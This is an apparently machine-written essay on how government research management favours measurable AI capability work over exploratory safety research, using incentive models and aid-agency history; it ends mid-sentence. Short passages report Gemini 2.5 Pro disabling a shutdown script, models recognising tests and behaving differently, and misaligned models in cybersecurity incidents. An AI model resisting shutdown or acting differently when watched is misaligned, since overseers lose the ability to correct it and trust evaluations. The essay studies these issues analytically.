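# Legibility bias in state research management and its effect on exploratory AI safety research

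## What are legibility and exploratory safety research?

Governments fund a great deal of scientific research, and they must plan it, track it and justify its cost. This is easier when results come as numbers and arrive on schedule. Legibility bias is the tendency to give work more money and effort than its value justifies because its results are easy to report. In artificial intelligence, the worry is that this bias could favor capability work, meaning research and engineering meant to make AI systems able to do more, over safety research, which tries to keep those systems from causing harm. If officials reward what they can count, they may pay for larger models and higher test scores and neglect slower attempts to understand what the models are doing.

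Suppose two managers report to the same ministry. The first spent the year overseeing a training run, the computation that produces a model. The run used 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP, the usual unit of size). The new model scores 74 percent on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, up from 61 percent for last year's model. The second manager's group spent the year on an idea for reading a model's internal workings, and the idea failed. An official with no training in the field can compare the first result with last year's or a rival country's. To judge the second, the official needs a specialist to explain what the group tried and whether anyone learned anything from the failure.

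The figures are invented, but the second manager has a real counterpart. A team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. These are small auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, and researchers hoped that each entry would match a concept a person could recognise. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on that team tested whether the dictionary could help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised by tricks that were absent from the training examples. A linear probe, a very simple classifier fitted directly to the model's internal activity, detected harmful intent almost perfectly. A detector that used one dictionary entry could not fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 entries fitted them but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar requests. The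 team then cut back its work on sparse autoencoders.

That result was useful. Simple probes turned out to need little compute to monitor models, and the team came to suspect that its field had put too much effort into autoencoders. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) similarly found that simpler methods did about as well on several tasks where autoencoders first looked promising. A post on related experiments, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, states that "a rigorous negative is still an important contribution", but such a result provides nothing to enter in the column where the first manager wrote 74.

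### Scott's forest

Legibility is how easily an outside authority can see, count and compare an activity. The term comes from James C. Scott, a political scientist and anthropologist at Yale University. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), he described how governments simplify complicated things so that officials can administer them from a distance.

Scott's first case is forestry in Prussia and Saxony in the late eighteenth century. The treasury cared only about a forest's yearly yield of timber and firewood. Its accounts left out the many other things villagers got from the forest, such as fodder, medicinal plants, bark for tanning, and grazing. To estimate the yield, foresters sent assistants through a sample plot with boxes of nails, using a different colour for each size of tree. The assistants marked every tree with the matching nail, and the number of nails left over showed how many trees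 of each size there were. From these counts and from measurements of a standard tree, foresters built tables that let an official work out the amount of wood in a whole forest without visiting it.

The foresters then went from describing the forest to replanting it to suit their tables. They cleared mixed old woodland and planted Norway spruce or Scots pine, all of one age, in straight rows. The new forest was easy to count and cut and, for one generation of trees, very productive. The second generation did much worse, and Scott cites an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce. The first planting had lived off soil that the old forest had built up, and the foresters had removed the undergrowth, dead wood and variety of species that renewed it. A generation of spruce takes about eighty years, so the people who decided to replant saw mostly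 good figures.

The harm in the forestry case came mostly from two things rather than from counting trees. The foresters remade the forest to fit the count, and the trees they counted turned out to depend on things they had left out. Anyone who applies the case to research has to show that both happen there too. Research differs from forestry in at least one helpful way, because scientists can complain long before eighty years have passed.

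### When a preference for measurable work is reasonable

Asking for evidence does not in itself make a funder biased. Suppose one project is certain to yield 10 units of benefit and another has a 10 percent chance of yielding 200. The risky project is worth 20 units on average, and a government with hundreds of projects can choose between them on that basis. Officials who choose the safe project because it will look better in the annual report show legibility bias. But the 10 percent estimate probably came from the applicants. If impartial specialists put the chance at 3 percent, the risky project is worth only 6 units on average, and the safe project is the better choice.

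A funder's preference for measurable work therefore proves nothing by itself. Someone also has to estimate the value of the work the funder passed over, which is difficult because that work is hard to measure.

The autoencoder episode supports the case for measurement. Google DeepMind's team could track how accurately an autoencoder reproduced a model's internal activity for a given number of active dictionary entries, and that figure improved. But in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from late 2025, the researchers write that they could not say what the improvement meant, and that they would have progressed faster had they checked the method against practical tasks from the start. They now want to judge research by what they call proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for a goal concerning future ones. They also acknowledge that these tasks can mislead.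 A lie detector that catches only a model's open admissions that it should lie would score very well on a test made of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

### What research managers count

Congress defined some of the terms used in public management in the U.S. Code's section on *Federal Government and agency performance plans* (2011). Inputs are the resources a programme spends, such as money or hours of work. Outputs are the products or services it delivers, which in research means papers, tools and models. Outcomes are the benefits it is meant to produce.

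The first manager's 10²⁶ operations are an input. The model is an output, and the benchmark score describes that output. Neither number measures an outcome, such as doctors diagnosing a disease earlier, so a report can be perfectly legible and contain nothing about benefits. Safety research has inputs and outputs that are just as easy to list, such as researchers and papers, but its outcome is often a harm that never occurs.

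A milestone is a result promised by a set date, which a funder uses to judge the project. At a go/no-go review, scheduled in advance, the funder continues or ends the project depending on whether it met its milestone. The main alternative is expert review, in which specialists and users judge a programme's quality and relevance without a numerical target. The US National Academies' *Evaluating Federal Research Programs* (1999) placed research on a spectrum from incremental development to fundamental projects. Managers can predict the results of incremental development within narrow limits and often measure them rigorously. Fundamental projects have unpredictable results, and the study recommended expert review for them.

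### Basic, applied and exploratory research

Government statistics use a different set of labels. The Defense Department defines basic research, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Basic research*, as research aimed at knowledge and understanding "rather than the practical application" of them. Applied research aims at a practical use. The US National Science Foundation's *Definitions of Research and Development* assigns the label by "the objectives of the investigator", so two laboratories could run the same experiment and report it under different labels. Mission-directed research, which an agency funds to serve a stated practical goal, can be basic or applied. The Defense Department, for example, has a practical purpose but also has a budget line for basic research.

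These labels affect budgets. The White House's *Fiscal Year 2028 RD Priorities Memorandum* (2026) told agencies to report what percentage of their research portfolio falls into each class and to name the programmes they propose to use to shift the balance.

Exploratory research is research whose useful results, and sometimes whose questions, nobody can specify in advance. None of the official labels, such as "basic" and "applied", identifies it. Basic research can have a fully specified result, as when someone measures a physical constant to one more decimal place. Applied research can be exploratory, because an investigator trying to find out why a product fails may have no idea at the start what the answer will look like. An agency could therefore raise its reported share of basic research without funding any more exploration.

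### Interpretability and alignment research

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The two fields overlap because alignment researchers often use interpretability tools. Both fields include exploratory and well-specified work, and Google DeepMind describes examples of both kinds in each field.

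A project led by Christina Lu and supervised by Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic began with the question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot adopts when it talks to users. The group tried things for a month or two without a clear goal. It could frame a testable question only after it found a direction in the model's internal activity that seemed to correspond to that character. The question was whether holding the model to that direction would make it harder to manipulate. The DeepMind researchers doubt that the project would have succeeded if the group had begun with a test. In the hidden-goal exercise, also in interpretability, one group of researchers by contrast trains a model to have a secret goal, and a second group tries to discover it. An official can write this exercise into a contract because everyone can see whether the second group found the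 goal.

In alignment, the DeepMind team investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The behaviour looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found what they took to be confusion between two instructions, to finish a set of mathematics problems and to permit the shutdown. When they rewrote the prompt to give shutdown absolute priority, the model always complied. No one could have promised that finding in advance as a milestone. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang worked on a much more clearly defined problem. Every example in a set of training data contained a misleading cue, and they had to stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data. Several of their methods failed along the way, but the test of success stayed the same.

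Exploratory work can also have metrics. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao defends the goal of understanding neural networks completely and argues that the field can measure its progress towards it. One test replaces part of a model's activity with activity simulated from a human-readable explanation, and checks whether the model still performs as well. But the strictest tests he knows of give every existing technique a score of exactly zero, so researchers have to use weaker tests in the meantime. Gao thinks they have little incentive to be more rigorous, because nobody wants to publish a more rigorous result that looks no more impressive than the last one. Most budget officers would read an accurate annual report that showed zero for several years running as a sign of failure.

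### The claim in four links

The claim that state management disfavours exploratory safety research is really four claims, each of which depends on different evidence:

1. Capability results are easier to measure than safety results.
2. State managers must reward what they can measure.
3. Those rewards change which research people do.
4. The effect is stronger in a state than in a company.

The claim about measurement is about the research itself, so its truth doesn't depend on who funds the research. It can only be a claim about averages, because some safety work, such as a hidden-goal exercise, is easier to score than many capability projects. It may also hold for only some safety problems, which the AI safety writer Wei Dai has divided into legible and illegible ones.

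The claim about managers is weakest where it says "must". US performance laws require agencies to set measurable goals, but Congress allowed the budget office to accept a descriptive goal where a number is not feasible. Research managers' freedom in practice is documented and differs between agencies.

Even a manager who rewards only numbers may change very little, because scientists can describe the same work in new words and carry on. Economists' models of incentives predict when effort will actually move from one task to another, but data are needed to show whether it has. At National Academies workshops on the new performance law in 1998, before agencies had filed their first performance reports, some participants feared that the emphasis on short-term applied results would draw money away from long-term research. Within interpretability, the forum post *The pragmatic interpretability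 trap* similarly argues that a scoreboard for measurable interventions "eats" the one for understanding. The claim is plausible, but it rests on one critic's argument rather than a count of projects.

Intuition is least helpful in judging whether states are more prone to the bias than companies. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, a private laboratory, moved towards measurable tasks because it was disappointed with slow progress, with no ministry involved. On the other hand, industrial managers told the National Academies that their firms paid for basic research whose results they could not quantify, and relied on knowledgeable people to judge it. If states and companies are equally prone to the bias, the other three claims could still be true, but moving AI research from one to the other would not correct the bias.

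## Why would measuring one kind of work reduce another?

Time spent on one task is unavailable for others, so rewarding one task can draw effort away from the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when this happens, starting with the example of schoolteachers. Some reformers wanted to tie teachers' pay to their students' test scores, expecting teachers to work harder. Critics expected teachers to drill the basic skills that appear on the tests and neglect creative thinking and writing. Earlier economic models could not represent the critics' concern because the worker in them had only one task and chose only how hard to work at it.

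In economic terms, a research ministry is a principal, the party that pays for work, and one of its scientists is an agent, the party that does the work.

### Two tasks and one bonus

The scientist has two tasks. Task 1 is raising a benchmark score, which the ministry can measure. Task 2 is exploratory research, which it cannot. Write t₁ and t₂ for the effort she puts into each, and suppose that her work is worth this much to the ministry:

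value = 2√(t₁ × t₂)

If she neglects either task completely, the product under the square root is zero, so the value is zero. For a given total effort, an even split produces the most value.

The crucial assumption is that her cost of working depends only on her total effort, T = t₁ + t₂, so an hour of one task tires her exactly as much as an hour of the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people like working up to a point, so she will do some work even without a bonus. Suppose that point is 10 units of effort, and that working any other amount costs her ½(T − 10)².

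On a flat salary, she works 10 units. She does not care how she divides them, so she agrees when the ministry asks for 5 on each task. The value is 2√(5 × 5) = 10.

The ministry now offers a bonus of 2 for each unit of effort on the benchmark. Exploratory research is equally tiring and earns nothing, so she moves all her effort to the benchmark. She also works longer. The burden of one more unit of effort is T − 10, and she keeps adding effort until that equals the bonus of 2, at T = 12. The ministry gets 12 units of effort instead of 10, but the value is 2√(12 × 0) = 0.

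A smaller bonus also yields zero value. At 0.1 per unit, she works 10.1 units, all on the benchmark. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in this situation is a fixed wage with no bonus. Older explanations of fixed wages relied on workers' dislike of an uncertain income, but this result holds even for a worker who is indifferent to risk. It also holds when the ministry can measure the benchmark work perfectly, because the problem comes from the task it cannot measure.

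A ministry that understood all this would not offer the bonus, and some private buyers seem to understand it. Contracts for commercial buildings often reward the builder for finishing on time, but contracts for remodelling a home rarely do, although delays are common and very annoying. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that this is because commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so the builder can't sacrifice it to finish sooner. They admit that the reason may instead be that homeowners keep changing the design, which would void any deadline. Their model predicts what happens if a funder rewards the measured task anyway, but it doesn't explain why a funder would, so it does not predict legibility bias by itself.

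### What the result depends on

The bonus reduces exploratory work only if the two tasks compete for effort. Suppose the scientist instead has a separate store of energy for each, so that her cost is ½(t₁ − 5)² + ½(t₂ − 5)². A bonus of 1 on the benchmark then raises her effort there from 5 to 6 and leaves her exploratory work at 5. The value rises from 10 to 2√30, or about 10.95. This gain exceeds the 0.5 that the extra effort costs her, so the bonus is worth paying.

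Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula covers the cases in between. When the agent does some of the unmeasured task without reward, the best bonus on the measured task is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ is the value of a little more measured work and B₂ the value of a little more unmeasured work. The fraction, which comes from the agent's costs, is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. The principal should therefore subtract the value of the displaced work before setting the bonus. If doing one task makes the other easier, the fraction is negative and the bonus should be larger. This could happen in AI research if, for instance, someone who builds tests of a model keeps finding odd behaviour that deserves open-ended investigation.

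Organisations can also separate the tasks. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, with stronger incentives for the first. An AI laboratory could put one team on training runs and another on interpretability, so that a bonus for the first team would take no hours from the second. But somebody above both teams still divides the money, staff posts and computing time. If that person's standing depends on benchmark scores, the model applies to how they divide the budget, just as it applies to how a scientist divides the working day. A government that paid for capability work entirely with new money would avoid the trade-off at this level too.

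The result depends just as much on the formula for value. Replacing 2√(t₁ × t₂) with t₁ + t₂ makes each kind of work useful without the other, and the original bonus then raises the value from 10 to 12. Incentive theory cannot settle which formula to use. People who think that powerful models are worth little or are dangerous unless someone understands them will find the first natural, while those who expect ordinary engineering to solve most safety problems will prefer something closer to the second.

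The scientist in the example abandons exploration completely only because she has no preference between the tasks, but most researchers do have one. In 1994 the political scientist John DiIulio criticised economists for treating members of organisations as self-interested agents who need the right incentives, and The American Interest's *Principled Agents* (2013) took up his criticism. Professional norms can sustain good work that nobody can measure. A bonus on benchmark work would therefore probably reduce exploration by an amount that depends on how much the researchers care about exploration.

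### A model of exploration

Exploration produces information that is useful even when the attempt fails. Holmstrom and Milgrom leave this out and treat exploratory research as one more task that is hard to measure. Manso (2011) built the model in *Motivating Innovation* around the value of that information. An agent works for two periods and either succeeds or fails in each. He can use a known method or try a new one whose chance of success nobody knows.

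Suppose the known method succeeds half the time each year. The new method has a 0.35 chance of always working, and otherwise it never works. A researcher who tries it and sees it fail goes back to the known method the next year.

If he uses the known method in both years, he can expect 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.00 successes. If he explores, he can expect 0.35 successes in the first year. In the second year there is a 0.35 chance that he is using a method that always works, which adds 0.35. There is a 0.65 chance that he is back on the known method, which adds 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.325. The total is 0.35 + 0.35 + 0.325 = 1.025. Exploring is slightly better, even though the new method is less likely to work in the first year.

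Now suppose that one failure ends the funding. With the known method, he has a 0.5 chance of success in the first year. He gets a second year only if he succeeds, so the second year adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, for a total of 0.75. Exploring gives him 0.35 in each year, for a total of 0.70. He can no longer gain 0.325 by returning to the known method after a failure, so the known method is now the better choice from the start.

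| Plan | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known method, funding continues | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Explore, funding continues | 0.35 | 0.35 + 0.325 | 1.025 |
| Known method, one failure ends funding | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Explore, one failure ends funding | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

The numbers are close because 0.35 is near the break-even point. With secure funding, the new method is worth trying if its chance of working is above one third. If funding is cancelled after one failure, that chance must be above three eighths, so a researcher on those terms passes over every idea whose chance of working falls between the two.

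When the ministry cancels a project, it can give the second year's money to someone else who uses the known method. If it does, its expected totals return to 1.025 for exploring and 1.00 for the known method, so it should still want the researcher to explore. But the researcher's own successes end when his funding does, so he will choose the known method unless something else about the job protects him. Manso gives academic tenure as an example of such protection in *Incentives for Innovation* (2008), a summary of his research for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

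Manso also worked out how to pay an agent whose choice of method the principal cannot see. Paying for success in the first year is a mistake, because the known method is more likely to produce it. Two successes in a row are better evidence of exploration, since in the example an explorer achieves them with probability 0.35, compared with 0.25 for someone who stays with the known method. For riskier ideas, an early failure can be the best evidence that the agent explored, and the principal may then pay extra for it. In Manso's model, an agent who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails.

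Ederer and Manso tested this in a laboratory in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*. Their subjects ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods and could either fine-tune the previous manager's decisions or try something different, such as a new location. Some received a fixed wage, some a share of all profits, and some a share of the profits from the second half only. The last group, who could fail early without losing money, innovated more and performed better than both other groups. This supports Manso's reasoning about incentives, but the subjects learned their exact profit after every period, and exploratory research lacks such feedback. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso looked for the same pattern among working biomedical scientists in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011).

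### Telling exploration from drift

A funder that tolerates failure will also tolerate people who do nothing. Suppose a ministry funds 200 researchers on the generous terms above. Half try the new method, and the other half drift, spending the money without producing or learning anything. After a year, 65 of the explorers and all 100 drifters have failed, so only about 39 percent of those who failed had tried the new method. In the second year, the 65 explorers return to the known method and about half succeed, so explorers make up roughly a quarter of those who have failed twice. The second year's results help the ministry identify the drifters, but by then it has paid them for two years. In a field where real exploration takes five years to show any result, the ministry could not use the first four years' results to distinguish explorers from drifters.

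Specialists can often tell the difference sooner by looking at how someone works. In a small field, though, the specialists have usually trained, hired and reviewed one another. If they alone decide which ideas are promising, they can keep funding their own approach, and outsiders have no figures to challenge them with. The specialists may sincerely believe in their approach, as interpretability researchers believed in sparse autoencoders until simpler methods matched or beat them on practical tasks.

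Officials who award grants can also pursue their own goals. *Contracts Offered by Bureaucrats* (Lawarrée, 2013) models an official who has a fixed budget and may steer policy away from what the funding authority wants. In the model, this combination leads her to offer contracts with weak incentives. An undemanding grant may therefore be a sensible way to protect exploration, or it may come from an official pursuing her own preferences, and a legislature will find it hard to tell which.

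Manso's own results support part of this case for measurement, because the threat of ending a project discourages idleness as well as exploration. When exploring takes little more effort than the known method, the main danger is that the agent will do nothing, so the principal benefits from ending projects somewhat too readily. The principal should continue some projects that look like failures when exploring takes much more effort, because the main danger is then that the agent will use the known method instead.

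Exploration also requires feedback. The researcher in the example gains from exploring only because he finds out whether the new method failed. Otherwise he would have to keep using the new method in the second year, and he could expect 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70 successes, against 1.00 for the known method. So someone should measure early results and report them to the researcher. The harm in the example comes from penalizing the first bad result. Manso adds that a principal who can get even a rough indication of what the agent actually did should base part of the pay on it. Expert reviewers could supply that indication if they are independent enough, and funding designs differ in how they try to ensure that independence.

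### Why governments may be more exposed

Government scientists seldom receive a bonus for each benchmark point. Their rewards are next year's budget, a promotion or a renewed project, and the ministry that controls these has to justify its decisions to people outside science. James Q. Wilson, a political scientist who studied American government agencies, offered a useful way to think about that difficulty in his book *Bureaucracy* (1989). He sorted agencies by what their managers can observe. Natsios (2010), in *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development*, sets out Wilson's four types with these examples:

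| Type of agency | Can managers see the work? | Can they see its outcome? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Social Security Administration |
| Procedural | Yes | No | Occupational Safety and Health Administration |
| Craft | No | Yes | Army Corps of Engineers |
| Coping | No | No | Police departments, State Department |

Wilson uses "outputs" to mean employees' day-to-day work, rather than papers, tools and models.

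A large training run looks like production work, since a manager can see the chips running and the score at the end, although the score itself doesn't benefit anyone. The hidden-goal exercise in interpretability resembles craft work. The manager may not follow what the investigators are doing, but can see whether they found the goal. Open-ended interpretability is harder to classify because the answer depends on the observer's training. A manager trained in the field can read the experiments and judge whether they are sensible, which makes the work procedural. A budget examiner without that training can't learn much from either the work or its outcome, so to them the same laboratory is a coping organisation. Government funding passes through many non-specialists, so more government research will look this way to the people who decide.

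*The Problem of Defining Agency Success* (Wilson, 1993) examines how coping organisations deal with this problem, using police departments as its example. Police departments cannot measure their effect on public safety, because so much else affects crime, so they report response times and arrest rates, which may have no connection with it. Wilson thought private managers had a stronger incentive than public ones to go and see for themselves, because their pay and jobs depend more on the organisation's performance. He proposed that the police measure smaller things. A department could pay a resident to count suspected drug dealers on a particular street at set times, or survey the neighbours before and after it tried something. He thought such local measures could be valid even when the city-wide crime rate pointed the other way. Research has close equivalents, such as checking whether an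 interpretability method helps with one specific practical task. Research can therefore be measurable even when its final outcome is not. But Wilson expected only a minority of police chiefs to take the trouble.

Annual budgets add a problem of timing, and Manso's model shows how large it can be. Keep the known method that succeeds half the time, and let the researcher try the new one for a year within a project of N years. If the new method works, which has probability q, he gets N successes. If it fails, he can expect (N − 1)/2 from the years that remain. The known method gives N/2. Exploring breaks even when

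q × N + (1 − q) × (N − 1)/2 = N/2

and the solution is q = 1/(N + 1). Over ten years a new method is worth trying if its chance of working is above one in eleven. Over two years the chance must be above one in three, and if only the current year counts, it must be better than one in two. Manso also shows that a series of short contracts can never motivate exploration as cheaply as one long contract, and that in some cases no series of short contracts can motivate it at all. For routine work they do just as well. A yearly budget does not have to mean a yearly verdict, since a legislature can keep renewing a programme without asking for results each time. The researchers have to believe that it will.

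Government agencies also tend to have several overseers. Natsios, who ran the US Agency for International Development (USAID), counts about half a dozen there, including its inspector general, the White House budget office, Congress's audit office and several congressional committees. Wilson expected such controls to multiply, because when either the president or Congress acquires a new way of controlling agencies, the other soon copies it.

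*Incentives in Common Agency* notes that economic theory generally treats disagreement among principals as an obstacle to strong incentives. If one overseer rewards publications and another rewards finished tools, the two incentives may partly cancel out. That could help, since Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend weak incentives for work that is hard to measure. But every overseer wants its own report, and reports take time, which the incentive models leave out. If reports take 2 of the scientist's 10 units of effort and she divides the other 8 equally, the value of her work falls from 10 to 8 even without any bonus. In an informal survey in the late 1980s, Nena Vreeland, a USAID officer, asked colleagues just back from the field how they had spent their week. She recalled that routine requirements took almost all of it.

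Officials are also more likely to be blamed for some mistakes than for others. Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* (2005) explains that complaints are one of the main triggers for investigations of public agencies. People complain only about mistakes that hurt them, so a guilty suspect does not complain when the police fail to arrest him. Officials learn to avoid too many complaints. When a research project fails, people can identify the project, its cost and its manager. Nobody can complain about a discovery that a cautious ministry never funded, because nobody knows what it would have been. An official who wants a quiet career will therefore prefer projects that are unlikely to fail visibly, even if the law sets no numerical target.

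### The most measurable aid programmes

The most forceful argument that these pressures changed what a government paid for is about foreign aid. Natsios states as a principle of development theory that the programmes "most precisely and easily measured are the least transformational", and that the most transformational are the least measurable. By transformational, he means leaving behind institutions that keep working after the aid stops. An aid agency can vaccinate children and count them, but teaching a health ministry to run its own vaccinations takes years and depends on local politicians, so the result is late and uncertain.

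Natsios believes USAID moved towards work it could count. In Wilson's terms, it was partly a craft and partly a coping organisation, but from the 1990s reformers tried to run it as a production agency. Health programmes grew from about 6 percent of the US foreign aid budget in 1995 to nearly 30 percent in 2008. Programmes for the rule of law and good governance received 8 percent in 2009, or 4 percent without Iraq and Afghanistan. In the 1980s the agency awarded 17,000 to 18,000 scholarships to people from developing countries, which its officers considered its most successful work. By 2010 it awarded fewer than 1,000 a year, which Natsios blames on demands for outcome measurements that the scholarships could not produce quickly.

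These figures fit his argument but do not show that measurement was the cause. Natsios himself says that health aid has no organised opponents, while governance programmes threaten powerful people in the countries that receive them. The United States also began a very large programme against HIV/AIDS in this period, for strong reasons besides ease of counting. Whether measurable aid is worth less depends on what one values, since a vaccination campaign can save a great many lives even if it leaves no institution behind.

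Natsios's account of audits is better evidence of how the pressure worked. Herbert Beckington, the agency's inspector general from 1977 to 1994, attacked development projects for missed deadlines and incomplete paperwork, which Natsios considered normal when working through weak local institutions. After newspapers published photographs of investigators leading two senior officers away in handcuffs, staff throughout the agency became more concerned with compliance. Natsios was then working in emergency relief, and was surprised that Beckington left his bureau alone even though it spent money in war zones where accounting was difficult. He later concluded that the bureau's fast, visible and measurable results had protected it. Beckington would have answered that he was guarding billions of dollars in places where fraud was easy, and Natsios's essay does not show how much money would have gone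 missing without him.

*A Clash of Bureaucracies* (2021), in The Foreign Service Journal, recommended the essay to USAID's incoming leaders and said that officers quickly learn its lesson in the field. This suggests that practitioners find the claim believable, but it does not test it. Two cases in the essay suggest that a strict inverse rule is too strong. From late 2001 the agency helped to build a network of health clinics across Afghanistan, the kind of institution-building Natsios favours. His staff told him that measurable results would take at least six or seven years. By 2008 the death rate among children under five had fallen by 26 percent. Researchers from two universities also studied the agency's democracy and governance programmes from 1985 to 2005 and found a significant positive effect on the countries' democracy scores. Some of that effect appeared only several years after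 the spending, too late for the annual reports on which the programmes' budgets depended.

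## Is safety progress harder to measure than capability progress?

Every year, a capability laboratory can report how much computation it used for training, how its models scored on benchmarks and how long a task they can complete. Training compute is the easiest of these to state. A common estimate, in operations, is 6 times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) it trains on. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

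Training compute is an input, but it predicts test results well. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) ranked models by training compute and by general capability. The two rankings had a 96.5 percent correlation for base models, which have not been trained as chatbots. A correlation of 100 percent would mean the order was the same. An official who knows only the size of a training run can make a good guess at where the model will rank in capability.

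Task length is a newer measure. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person would need. METR (January 2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave these values among others:

| Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes |
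| GPT-5 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes |

A correction that March lowered the recent values by up to 20 percent, which hardly changes the trend.

### How capability measures fail

METR's measure soon reached its limit. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the time horizon was at least 16 hours, because its tasks do not support reliable estimates beyond that. The estimate also depends on the required success rate. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a METR figure of only 70 minutes for the best model of the time at an 80 percent success rate. It also reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, scoring too high for them to show further progress.

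Some benchmarks contain faulty items. SWE-bench Verified gives models real software problems to fix and runs tests on their solutions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed, and announced in February 2026 that at least 59 percent had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The error rate across the whole benchmark may be lower, since OpenAI chose the problems most likely to be faulty. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, nonetheless rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

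Results also depend on the test harness, meaning the software and instructions around the model. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared some of their rankings with those from HELM, an older collection of results. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks but 0.25 on four others that required an answer in exactly the right form. This difference is probably because HELM showed the models worked examples first and Desai and colleagues did not. The two collections had only three models in common, so these figures are rough.

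An official can still get a usable capability ranking, because the benchmarks largely agree. Desai and colleagues found that a knowledge test and a reasoning test ranked models about as similarly as two reasoning tests did. This makes it harder to study reasoning separately, but it also means that officials can usually replace a faulty capability benchmark with another without changing the order much.

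### Which safety results have a score

Some safety work is as easy to score as capability work. A jailbreak is a prompt that tricks a model into giving help it should refuse. Ren and colleagues tested models with 1,405 human-written jailbreak templates and a list of 410 harmful behaviours. The score is the share of attacks that fail, and a team that raises it from 60 to 80 percent has a clear result to report. A model could get a perfect score by refusing everything, so the team also needs to report how often the model refuses harmless requests. Desai and colleagues found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

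Researchers can also measure how well they have fixed a known failure. For example, they can test how often a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief, retrain it and test again.

Other safety results have no obvious score. When a researcher explains how a model arrives at its answers, there is no known correct explanation to compare hers with. A researcher who proposes an alignment method for much stronger models cannot test it on them, because they do not exist yet. She can try it on a model several times larger than the one she developed it for, but she still has to argue that the next generation will respond the same way.

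Safety can be harder to measure than capability because a model can behave well when it recognises a test, but it cannot fake a solution to a problem that is too hard for it unless it has access to the answer. Chan and colleagues write that leading models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour, so evaluations may underestimate misalignment. They suggest that safety research may be harder to speed up than capability research because researchers cannot easily tell whether safety is improving.

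Anthropic has had this difficulty. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, it acknowledged that its pre-release auditing had given no warning of misalignment that severe. It then added tests for the behaviours it had discovered, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Anthropic can now count these failures, but it had to discover them first.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

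A safety benchmark may produce a clear number but measure something other than safety. In *Safetywashing*, the best-known study of this problem, Ren and colleagues examined whether models do better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores so that every benchmark had the same average and spread, then calculated the weighted sum of scores that varied most between models, called the first principal component. It captured about 71 percent of the variation between models, so they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the rankings.

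For comparison, scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance tests, have a correlation of 81.5 percent. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 40 percent as low. A negative number in the table means more capable models were less safe on that benchmark.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
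|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoiding stereotypes when the facts are unclear | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
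| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biology | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely tied to capability. A ministry that demands safety numbers could therefore receive ones that rise whenever a laboratory trains a larger model. Ren and colleagues call presenting such gains as safety progress "safetywashing", and they name grant applications as one place where researchers have a reason to do it. They also criticise Google DeepMind for reporting part of the BBQ bias test as a safety measure. That part had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability, and BBQ's creators had included it only for comparison with the ambiguous questions.

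The choice of formula can decide whether a safety score tracks capability. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it says it is 70 percent sure. Suppose one model is right 90 percent of the time and always says it is 90 percent sure, while another is right 60 percent of the time and always says 60. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared gap between the stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

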